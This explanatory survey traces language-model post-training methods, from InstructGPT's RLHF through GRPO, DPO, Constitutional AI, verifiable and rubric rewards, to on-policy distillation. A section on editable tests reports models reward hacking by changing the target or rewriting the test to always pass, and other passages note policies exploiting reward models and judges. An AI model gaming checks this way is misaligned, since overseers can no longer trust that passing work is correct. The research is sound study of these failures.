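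OpenAI found that new labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original 40 did, which suggests that the model had not just learned those 40 people's tastes. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which might have favored it, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarizing, where the response should use only information from the prompt (21% of the time, against 41%). It wrote about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more toxic ones when asked to be offensive. It showed no improvement in tests for social bias. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

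But it got worse at some standard tests. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models without examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that need some calculation | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation from French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
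| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

For the last column, OpenAI mixed text from GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning, and the policy learned to predict it as GPT-3 had. This recovered most of the lost performance on SQuAD and translation, and labelers liked the responses no less, so OpenAI used it for the final InstructGPT. It hardly helped on DROP, where most of the decline came from imitating the demonstrations.

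A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a substitute. In tests on the smallest model, even a β of 2, a hundred times the usual value, didn't restore the lost scores, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty only measures differences on responses to the training prompts. If few of those prompts ask for a translation from French, the policy can get worse at translating with almost no increase in the penalty.

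### What looks like a teacher

InstructGPT learned to imitate human demonstrations before it learned from rewards, as AlphaGo did. The demonstrations are instructive feedback, but the policy stops imitating them when reinforcement learning begins, and a response unlike any demonstration can then earn a higher score. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. The demonstrations still influence training indirectly, because they determine where the policy starts and what kinds of response the labelers rank.

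The reference model looks even more like a teacher. It supplies a probability for every token the policy writes, and the policy loses reward for departing from it, much as DeepMind's kickstarted agents did when they departed from their teacher. But the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, which would already be the best policy if every response had the same score. Without a reward model, the policy would therefore have nothing to learn, whereas a student in distillation learns from a teacher that has learned something the student hasn't.

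Ziegler's style tasks are a partial exception. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep it coherent and on topic, so part of the desired behavior came from the reference model.

A mistake in the same project showed how much a model's behavior depends on the reward. A bug reversed the reward's sign while the researchers were asleep. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text natural. The labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. Samuel had predicted the same effect for his checkers program.

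InstructGPT's goal thus came from rankings made by people who were following instructions. Most of these labelers were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the labelers don't represent everyone the model affects. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room. During training, they told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

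InstructGPT's habit of hedging may also come from the labelers' instructions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the labelers, whom they had told to reward humility about uncertain things, came to prefer responses that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference.

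## Later methods that remove or replace a part of RLHF

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used four networks and a large set of human rankings. Researchers have since dropped the critic, the separate reward model, the human labelers and the learned reward, mostly one at a time. Each change lets researchers check whether the policy is still trained toward the same goal without that part.

### Several answers instead of a critic

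A score of 0.6 may be poor on an easy prompt and excellent on a hard one. The critic accounts for this by predicting a score for each prompt, which is then compared with the actual score. A simpler method is to have the policy answer the same prompt several times and compare the scores with one another.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, did this with a method called REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO. The baseline for each answer is the average score of the other answers. If the policy writes k answers and answer i scores Rᵢ, its advantage is

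Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other scores)/(k − 1)

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a close relative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation)

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The last three average 1/3, so the first answer's RLOO advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. All four scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the first answer's GRPO advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.

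| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the others | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| RLOO advantage | +2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | +2/3 |
| GRPO advantage | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. Training therefore makes all the tokens in the first and fourth answers more likely and all those in the other two less likely. If all four answers had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

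RLOO leaves an answer's own score out of its baseline because a baseline must not depend on the action. GRPO includes it, but with four answers this shrinks the average update by just a quarter. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which has a larger effect because a difference that may be pure noise can then count as much as the difference between right and wrong. If a reward model gave the four answers 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the RLOO advantages would be less than 0.01 in size, while the GRPO advantages would still be +1 and −1.

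The group's average estimates the same quantity as the critic's prediction before the first token. It is noisy, but it can't be badly out of date, because the policy has just generated the answers. However, it can't provide a new estimate halfway through an answer.

Ahmadian and colleagues gave two reasons why a language model might not need a critic. First, a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less noisy than those of a network that starts from random weights. Second, if a whole response counts as a single action, as Ouyang and colleagues had described it, there are no intermediate steps for a critic to evaluate. Ahmadian and colleagues tested the first point by changing λ in PPO. The reward was highest at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, and fell steadily as the policy relied more on the critic's intermediate predictions.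 PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did not hurt performance.

They then compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on dialogue, using models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged how often each model's response was better than a reference response from the dataset:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
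| RLOO, two answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| One answer, running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| One answer, critic as baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The 32-point gap in the last column probably overstates the harm a critic does. PPO's responses in that run averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four answers, so the run may have gone badly. Ahmadian and colleagues also didn't check GPT-4's verdicts against human ones. Still, a much simpler method did at least as well as PPO. Both took their reward from the same model of human comparisons, so removing the critic didn't change what the policy was trained to maximize.

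DeepSeek dropped the critic partly for practical reasons. A critic is often as large as the policy, and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. With GRPO, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 math questions, sampling 64 answers to each. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems in MATH. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they show that GRPO works, but not whether it works better than PPO.

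### Why critics came back

GRPO became far more popular after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-source projects then stopped using critics. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is crude for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens before they answer. If a model reasons correctly for ten pages and makes a mistake on the last line, GRPO makes all ten pages less likely.

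Ordinary PPO did even worse on such tasks, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces this to two faults in how people trained the critic. The first was starting it as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI had done. According to ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025), a reward model tends to give unfinished answers low scores, so the copied critic begins by predicting too little reward for most of a long answer. The second fault was setting λ to 0.95. At a token 100 steps before the end, the final error then keeps only 0.6% of its weight, so the critic was learning almost entirely from its own predictions.

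The remedy for the first fault is to train the critic on answers from a frozen policy before reinforcement learning begins. For the second, the critic learns from the actual result (λ = 1) even if the policy uses a smaller λ. VAPO also adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 1.5, the final result keeps about half its weight at the first token of a long answer, however long it is. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with VAPO scored 60.4, compared with about 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for the best critic-free method at the time. VAPO included several other improvements, so the critic doesn't account for the whole gain.

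*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared training with a critic to an up-to-date version of GRPO on much larger models. With 397 billion parameters, the critic raised the average over five tests from 85.1 to 87.3. With 35 billion, it raised the average over seven tests from 76.4 to 80.5, though here the critic also helped to choose prompts of medium difficulty. The difference was largest when the 35-billion-parameter model wrote only one answer per prompt, which leaves no group to average. Training with a critic reached 80.9, while the better of two critic-free methods peaked at 70.4 and then declined. The critic added 0.6 points on a small math model trained with groups of answers.

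Developers of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, have their own reasons for keeping a critic. In *T1* (2026), an agent that worked in a computer terminal solved 46 of 89 test tasks both after 10 steps of GRPO and after 20, and its developers switched to PPO. Twenty steps is a short trial, but they describe a real problem. On hard tasks, all the attempts in a group may fail, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds that a critic can use information hidden from the policy, such as test results, and can help single out one bad tool call without penalizing the whole attempt.

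More than 1,200 training runs by Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence on when a critic is worth having. Training with a critic usually worked better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO usually caught up when each update used many. In math, the best critic-based version scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO with 4 or 16 attempts per update, while GRPO was level or ahead with 1,024 or more. For terminal agents, training with a critic scored up to 5.9 points higher with 128 or 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048.

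This is the trade-off between noise and bias, since averaging over more attempts removes only the noise. Longer tasks are noisier, so GRPO needs more attempts to match PPO. On a simulated pendulum, when each attempt lasted 5 steps, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. It needed 65,536 when each attempt lasted 200 steps. For the terminal agents, PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less computing. Each terminal result comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

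Current critics may also be worse than they could be. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that they can distinguish good answers from bad ones but fail to track how the value changes within an answer. Tracking those changes is supposed to be a critic's main advantage over a group average. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tries to improve the critic by having it write out its reasoning before it predicts a value.

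*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes freezing a well-trained critic, calibrating its predictions and continuing to train the policy with those predictions as the only reward. The same network then serves as a reward model, because new results no longer correct it and the policy is trained to raise its output.

### Direct preference optimization

Another line of work removes the reward model instead. It starts from the equation that links InstructGPT's reward to π*, the best policy under the KL penalty:

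r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z

RLHF first learns the reward r and then searches for the optimal policy π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that starts from the policy instead. DPO treats the policy in training as if it were already π* and works out which reward it would be optimal for. Training then adjusts the policy until that reward agrees with people's choices.

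The difficulty is Z, which is a sum over all possible responses and far too large to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and two responses to the same prompt have the same Z. If people preferred response y₁ to y₂, the difference is

d = β ln(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β ln(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))

and Z has dropped out. The predicted probability that people prefer y₁ is P = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and training reduces the loss −ln P. InstructGPT's reward model learned from the same loss, with its two scores in place of these two terms.

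Suppose β is 0.1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so d is 0, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, d becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, P rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. If people choose the first response 73% of the time, a perfect fit requires d = 1, so training has to change the ratio between the two probabilities by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A policy trained as in InstructGPT, with the same β and a score difference of 1, would have the same optimum.

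For each pair, the update raises the probability of the preferred response, lowers the probability of the other, and scales both changes by 1 − P. Pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly therefore have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

"Direct Preference Optimization" calls β ln(π/π_ref) the implicit reward. It also proves that this form can express any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so does not change the best policy.

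DPO has no critic, no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop, but human comparisons still determine what the policy learns. If someone swapped the winner and loser in every pair, the policy would learn to write the kind of response people had rejected. As in InstructGPT, the reference model serves as the policy's starting point rather than as a teacher.

DPO's bigger change is to the training data. In InstructGPT, the policy keeps generating new responses during training, and the reward model scores them. DPO trains the policy only on responses already in the dataset, so the policy gets no feedback on what it would currently generate. Because the loss depends only on the difference d, it can also fall while both responses become less likely, with the lost probability going to text that nobody has compared.

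In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue. Ahmadian and colleagues' DPO models won 66.6%, 39.0% and 61.9% of comparisons in the three tests above, more than PPO in both dialogue tests but fewer than RLOO in all three. DPO and RLOO aim for the same optimum when they use the same preference data and KL penalty, so the gap probably comes from how each method trains the policy. RLOO learns from the policy's own new answers, which seems to help.

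### Model judges and written principles

The comparisons don't have to come from people either. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harmful answers, although people still judged helpfulness. In their place, the researchers wrote a short list of principles, the constitution. The training had two stages:

1. The model answered a prompt, criticized its answer in the light of a principle and rewrote it. It then learned to produce the rewritten answers directly.
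2. The model read pairs of answers and chose the one that better followed a principle. A reward model learned from these choices, and reinforcement learning continued as in ordinary RLHF.

In stage 1, the model is a teacher, because the student learns to reproduce its rewritten answers. In stage 2, it is a judge that only compares answers. In Barto's terms, the teacher's feedback is instructive and the judge's is evaluative.

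*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reported that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) improved a policy even when the judge was exactly the same model as the policy at the start of training. In teacher-student training, by contrast, a student that started out identical to its teacher would learn nothing by copying the teacher's outputs, because it would already match them. A judge can still help because, as Barto and Dietterich explained, grading can be easier than doing.

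Lee and colleagues found that models trained with AI feedback did about as well as those trained with human feedback on summarizing, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They also tried skipping the reward model and having the AI judge score answers during reinforcement learning. This worked better than their standard version, perhaps because the judge scored each new answer directly, whereas the frozen reward model had been trained only on older ones.

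People still influence the goal, but earlier. They write the principles and the judge's instructions, and they produced much of the text and feedback the judge learned from. Anthropic chose the method partly because it let researchers change the objective without collecting new labels. OpenAI would have needed new rankings to keep its labelers' preference for hedging out of InstructGPT. With a constitution, a researcher can edit a sentence instead. Outsiders can also inspect the principles more easily than tens of thousands of rankings.

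The judge model still has to interpret a sentence such as "choose the less harmful answer". Forty labelers will disagree about difficult cases, and some of their mistakes will cancel out, but a single model is likely to make the same mistake every time, and the policy can learn it.

### Rewards from program checks

In some tasks, a program can check the answer, so nobody has to judge it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes two rewards, both based on rules written by programmers. One was for a correct result, which the program checked by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code, and the other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. R1-Zero began as a model that could only continue text, and it had no demonstrations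 to imitate.

DeepSeekMath and R1-Zero both used GRPO. DeepSeekMath's scores came from a trained reward model, while R1-Zero's came from a fixed function, as in the pole-balancing system and AlphaGo Zero. Researchers call R1-Zero's approach reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It can have the same policy, update rule and KL penalty as RLHF, but it is no longer RLHF because it doesn't use a model of human judgment to define success. Methods that only remove the critic or fold the reward model into the policy still use such a model.

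R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, which is unsurprising because its reward was for correct answers in the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek first trained the full model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and added a reward for staying in one language. After more reinforcement learning and another round of supervised training, a final stage aimed to make the model helpful and harmless. Only in that stage did DeepSeek use neural networks trained on preferences, which brought back human judgment for the qualities that the program couldn't check.

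Even where a program can check correctness, people have to decide what else to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives style, consistency and length as examples.

### When the policy can edit the test

A policy can still exploit a fixed reward function, even though the function involves no subjective judgment. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small environment to measure this. The model has to combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It can change both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the test. The reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers also ran a hidden check of each answer against the original problem, and counted an attempt as reward hacking if the test passed but the answer was wrong.

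Eight models went straight into reinforcement learning. Six of them got better at the arithmetic, although the loophole was open the whole time. The other two learned to cheat. One, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, cheated in about 60% of its final attempts, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then had the models that hadn't cheated imitate examples before learning from rewards. The examples were 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, and about 1.2% of them were cheats. The researchers had deliberately followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passes, so they chose the examples with the same faulty test that served as the reward. After both stages of training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 cheated in 96.3% of its attempts by rewriting the test so that it always passed. An 8-billion-parameter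 Llama 3.1 hardly ever cheated, despite the same preparation.

In another test with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. The models began to cheat later with 5% than with the larger shares, so the proportion of cheats made the difference.

Running a copy of the test that the model can't edit could close this loophole. In Go, no move changes how the game is scored, so the game satisfies Sutton and Barto's rule that the learner must not be able to alter its reward. That rule is harder to enforce for a coding agent, which may need to edit test files as part of its work. Khalifa and colleagues cite reports of the same kind of tampering in the training of commercial models.

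### Combining rewards in 2026

Recent technical reports describe training a single model with several kinds of reward. These reports come from Chinese developers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may combine these rewards differently.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the company StepFun, assigns a different kind of reward to each kind of task:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
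| Logic, instruction following and code | Programs that apply fixed rules |
| Science and mathematics | A model that checks the answer |
| Tasks without a checkable answer | A model that compares the response with a fixed reference response |
| Searching for information | A model that checks whether the response names the right things |
| Research reports | A model that applies a rubric |

On average, model checkers did 2% better than a standard program for checking mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, StepFun turns a judge model's comparison into a Bradley-Terry win rate and uses that as the reward. The 1952 formula is therefore still in use even when no person makes the comparison. A response gets no reward if it contains invented citations or overconfident claims. Another model checks the judge's reasoning and lowers the judge's training reward when the judge picks the right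 response for a bad reason.

A rubric is a list of separate criteria for a response. A judge model assesses the response on each one, and a program combines the results into a single number. The criteria for a report might include that it answers the question and that its sources support its claims. Rubrics extend the idea of a constitution by allowing criteria specific to one prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining program checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions gave better results than using either alone. Rubrics can also catch an answer that is correct for the wrong reasons, which a check of the final answer would accept.

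Rubric-based rewards have the same basic weakness as other rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's author wanted. The judge can make mistakes, and even a perfectly applied rubric can leave something out.

The company Z.ai combines three kinds of reward, partly because they have different weaknesses. According to *GLM-5* (2026), rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output a single score are efficient and consistent, but the policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in their scoring. Judges that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Z.ai uses all three for general conversation, where it wants responses that are correct, emotionally perceptive and good examples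 of their kind. For coding agents, it uses thousands of environments in which a program can check the result, and it replaces the critic with group averages.

Z.ai also adds responses by human experts as examples of style, because it found that training only on model-written responses tends to produce wordy, formulaic text. The experts' responses are demonstrations, like those that InstructGPT was trained to imitate.

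It is harder to tell how much human comparisons still contribute. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document these practices only partly. A judge trained on human comparisons passes on some of those people's preferences, even if nobody compares responses for the new model.

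These different rewards can train separate networks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek first trains expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then has a single student learn from more than ten of them.

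## On-policy distillation: the teacher's probabilities used as a reward

DeepSeek-V4's student learns from its teachers by on-policy distillation. The student generates an answer, a teacher assigns a probability to each token in it, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This is the form of teacher-student training closest to RLHF, because the student learns from scores on its own text.

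### From matching text to scoring it

Ordinary distillation trains a student language model on text that the teacher wrote, so the student can drift as the kart did in Ross's racing game.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied DAgger's remedy to language models. The student answered each prompt, the teacher gave its probabilities for the next token at every point in the answer, and the student learned to match them. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. Students improved 2.1 times as much as with the usual kinds of distillation on summarizing, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. In summarizing news, a student trained on 5% of the articles, without human-written summaries, beat students trained by older methods on all the articles and their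 summaries.

This is still supervised learning, since the program takes the student's text as given and computes an error at each token. At about the same time, *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treated distillation as reinforcement learning. The reward for a token was the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, and a policy gradient credited each token with its own reward and the rewards of all later tokens.

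Their students soon exploited this reward. Some wrote repeated phrases, which the teacher scored highly. Others wrote nothing, because the reward per token is negative on average, so a longer answer receives a larger total penalty. Gu and colleagues addressed the repetition by sampling each token from a mix of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities, and the empty answers by averaging the later rewards instead of summing them.

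In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by Kevin Lu, described a simpler version with a discount factor of 0, so that each token gets only its own score:

1. The student writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The teacher reads each answer once and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
3. The program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from that of the teacher's and uses the result as the token's advantage.
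4. A policy gradient updates the student.

RLHF code already compares the policy with the reference model in this way to compute the KL penalty. Thinking Machines therefore needed to change only one line, to replace the reference model with the teacher.

### Why a probability can serve as a reward

Let s be the text so far and a the next token. The KL divergence of the student from the teacher is

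KL(π_S, π_T) = Σ_a π_S(a|s) ln(π_S(a|s)/π_T(a|s))

Splitting the logarithm and reversing the sign gives

−KL(π_S, π_T) = Σ_a π_S(a|s) ln π_T(a|s) − Σ_a π_S(a|s) ln π_S(a|s)

The first sum is the student's average reward if it receives the teacher's log-probability, ln π_T, as the reward for each token. The rest, including its minus sign, is the student's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. Minimizing the KL divergence is therefore the same as maximizing this average reward plus the entropy.

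Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. A student that maximized only the teacher's log-probability would write the first token every time. With the student's entropy added to the objective, it does best by writing them 60% and 40% of the time, like the teacher.

For the policy gradient, the advantage of a token is

A(s, a) = ln π_T(a|s) − ln π_S(a|s)

Suppose the student can choose among three tokens:

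| Token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | +1.10 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.3 | −3.40 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The update makes A more likely if the student writes A, and makes B much less likely if it writes B. The average advantage, weighted by how often the student writes each token, is −0.92, which is minus the KL divergence.

With a discount factor of 0, this update is the same on average as the update in Agarwal's method with the same KL divergence, apart from a scaling for length. Neither method credits or penalizes a token for the text that follows it.

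Rusu's Atari students minimized the KL divergence in the other direction, that of the teacher from the student. This penalizes a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might do. A small student can't match the teacher everywhere, so it may give too much probability to text the teacher rarely writes. The divergence of the student from the teacher instead penalizes a student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, which usually makes its writing less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best direction depended on the task, and that the divergence of the student from the teacher worked much better for following instructions.

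### A score for every token

Unlike GRPO, on-policy distillation gives each token its own score, which comes from the teacher. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student with 4 billion parameters was asked about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. A much larger teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

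All these extra numbers make training much cheaper. Thinking Machines quotes these results from Alibaba's report on Qwen3, for a model that had already learned from teacher-written answers:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation reached a higher score for a tenth of the cost, but only because a strong teacher already existed.

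Thinking Machines also compared distillation with the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps, and the copy caught up in fewer than 10. Training the copy took 50 to 100 times less computing, partly because it could learn from shorter answers and smaller batches, though the 70 steps still have to be run once to produce the teacher. Lu explains that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for a good strategy, and a student can skip the search once a teacher has found one.

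The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of its internal documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

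### One student for many specialists

By 2026, several developers were using on-policy distillation to combine specialized models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher for each area. A single student then answers prompts from all the areas, and each teacher scores the answers in its own area. On most of the mathematics and coding tests, the student matched or beat the strongest teacher.

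As with Rusu's Atari students, the teachers' probabilities are all on the same scale, even though a mathematics teacher may have been trained with automated checks and a writing teacher with a reward model.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that each of its experts first learned from examples and then from GRPO with reward models suited to its area. The reward models therefore influence the final student only through the experts. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek's student learns from the teachers' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which gives a more accurate estimate of the KL divergence than scoring only the tokens the student wrote. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method with twelve teachers and a student of 250 billion parameters. Only one teacher scores each answer, so adding teachers doesn't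 increase the amount of scoring. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using seven teachers and scoring only the tokens the student wrote, which takes less computation.

Teachers seem to work best when developers train them from the student's own starting point. *MOPD* (2026) describes replacing the mathematics teacher of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a stronger outside model that had 235 billion parameters. The student's score fell from 51.5 to 45.6 on one test and from 65.3 to 51.6 on another. In a version that compared several likely tokens at each position, training collapsed around step 18 and both scores ended below 1.

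*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for success. The teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must be able to do something the student hasn't already encountered in training. A better model is not always a better teacher, because a higher test score alone doesn't satisfy the second condition.

### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

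Thinking Machines called the KL divergence "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. The teacher may be wrong, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the behavior is good.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, defined teacher hacking as a student getting closer to its teacher while getting further from the behavior that the teacher only approximates. Normally nobody can measure the second distance, so they used three models. An oracle stood for the truth, the teacher learned from the oracle's answers, and the student learned from the teacher. They could then measure the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle.

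Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of answers. It disappeared when either the teacher or the student generated new answers throughout training, which Tiapkin and colleagues attribute to the more diverse data. More varied prompts, or a larger fixed set of the teacher's answers, also helped. This result supports on-policy distillation, but their teacher had learned directly from the oracle. In two later studies, some on-policy students failed badly with other teachers.

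*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two teacher-student pairs on the AIME problems of 2024 to 2026. In the first pair, both models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was a version of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. In the second, the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion that had only been trained to continue text.

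| | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Answers that hit the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Second teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

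The training loss fell equally smoothly in both cases, so it didn't reveal the problem, but the cause was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained students' answers by the average advantage the teacher gave them. With the first teacher, higher-scoring answers were more often correct and also shorter. With the second, the highest-scoring answers were long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. The second teacher rarely wrote such text itself, so a teacher that writes well can still score badly. Qwen3 teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters had the same fault.

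Excluding every answer that reached the length limit raised the second student's average score on four tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though this left only about a tenth of its answers to train on. A student that had first been trained to imitate worked solutions avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%.

As far as Cui and colleagues could tell, the successful students did not learn to solve any new problems. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each AIME problem from each model, and sampled more from the original student on problems that only a trained student had solved. The original student solved 73 problems at least once. The two trained students tested solved 65 and 63, all of which the original had also solved. Distillation made correct answers more frequent, which is useful in practice. But these were small models with teachers that came from the same original model, and a teacher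 with different knowledge might add more.

### Why loops look like agreement

*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) examined the repetition more closely. On a fixed set of mathematics prompts, the share of answers containing loops rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% after it. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher predicts each token from text the student wrote. After a sentence has appeared several times, the most likely continuation is the same sentence again. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When Yu and colleagues had the teacher continue the students' loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. If both models give the next token a probability of 0.99, that token's advantage is 0, so the update does nothing to stop the loop.

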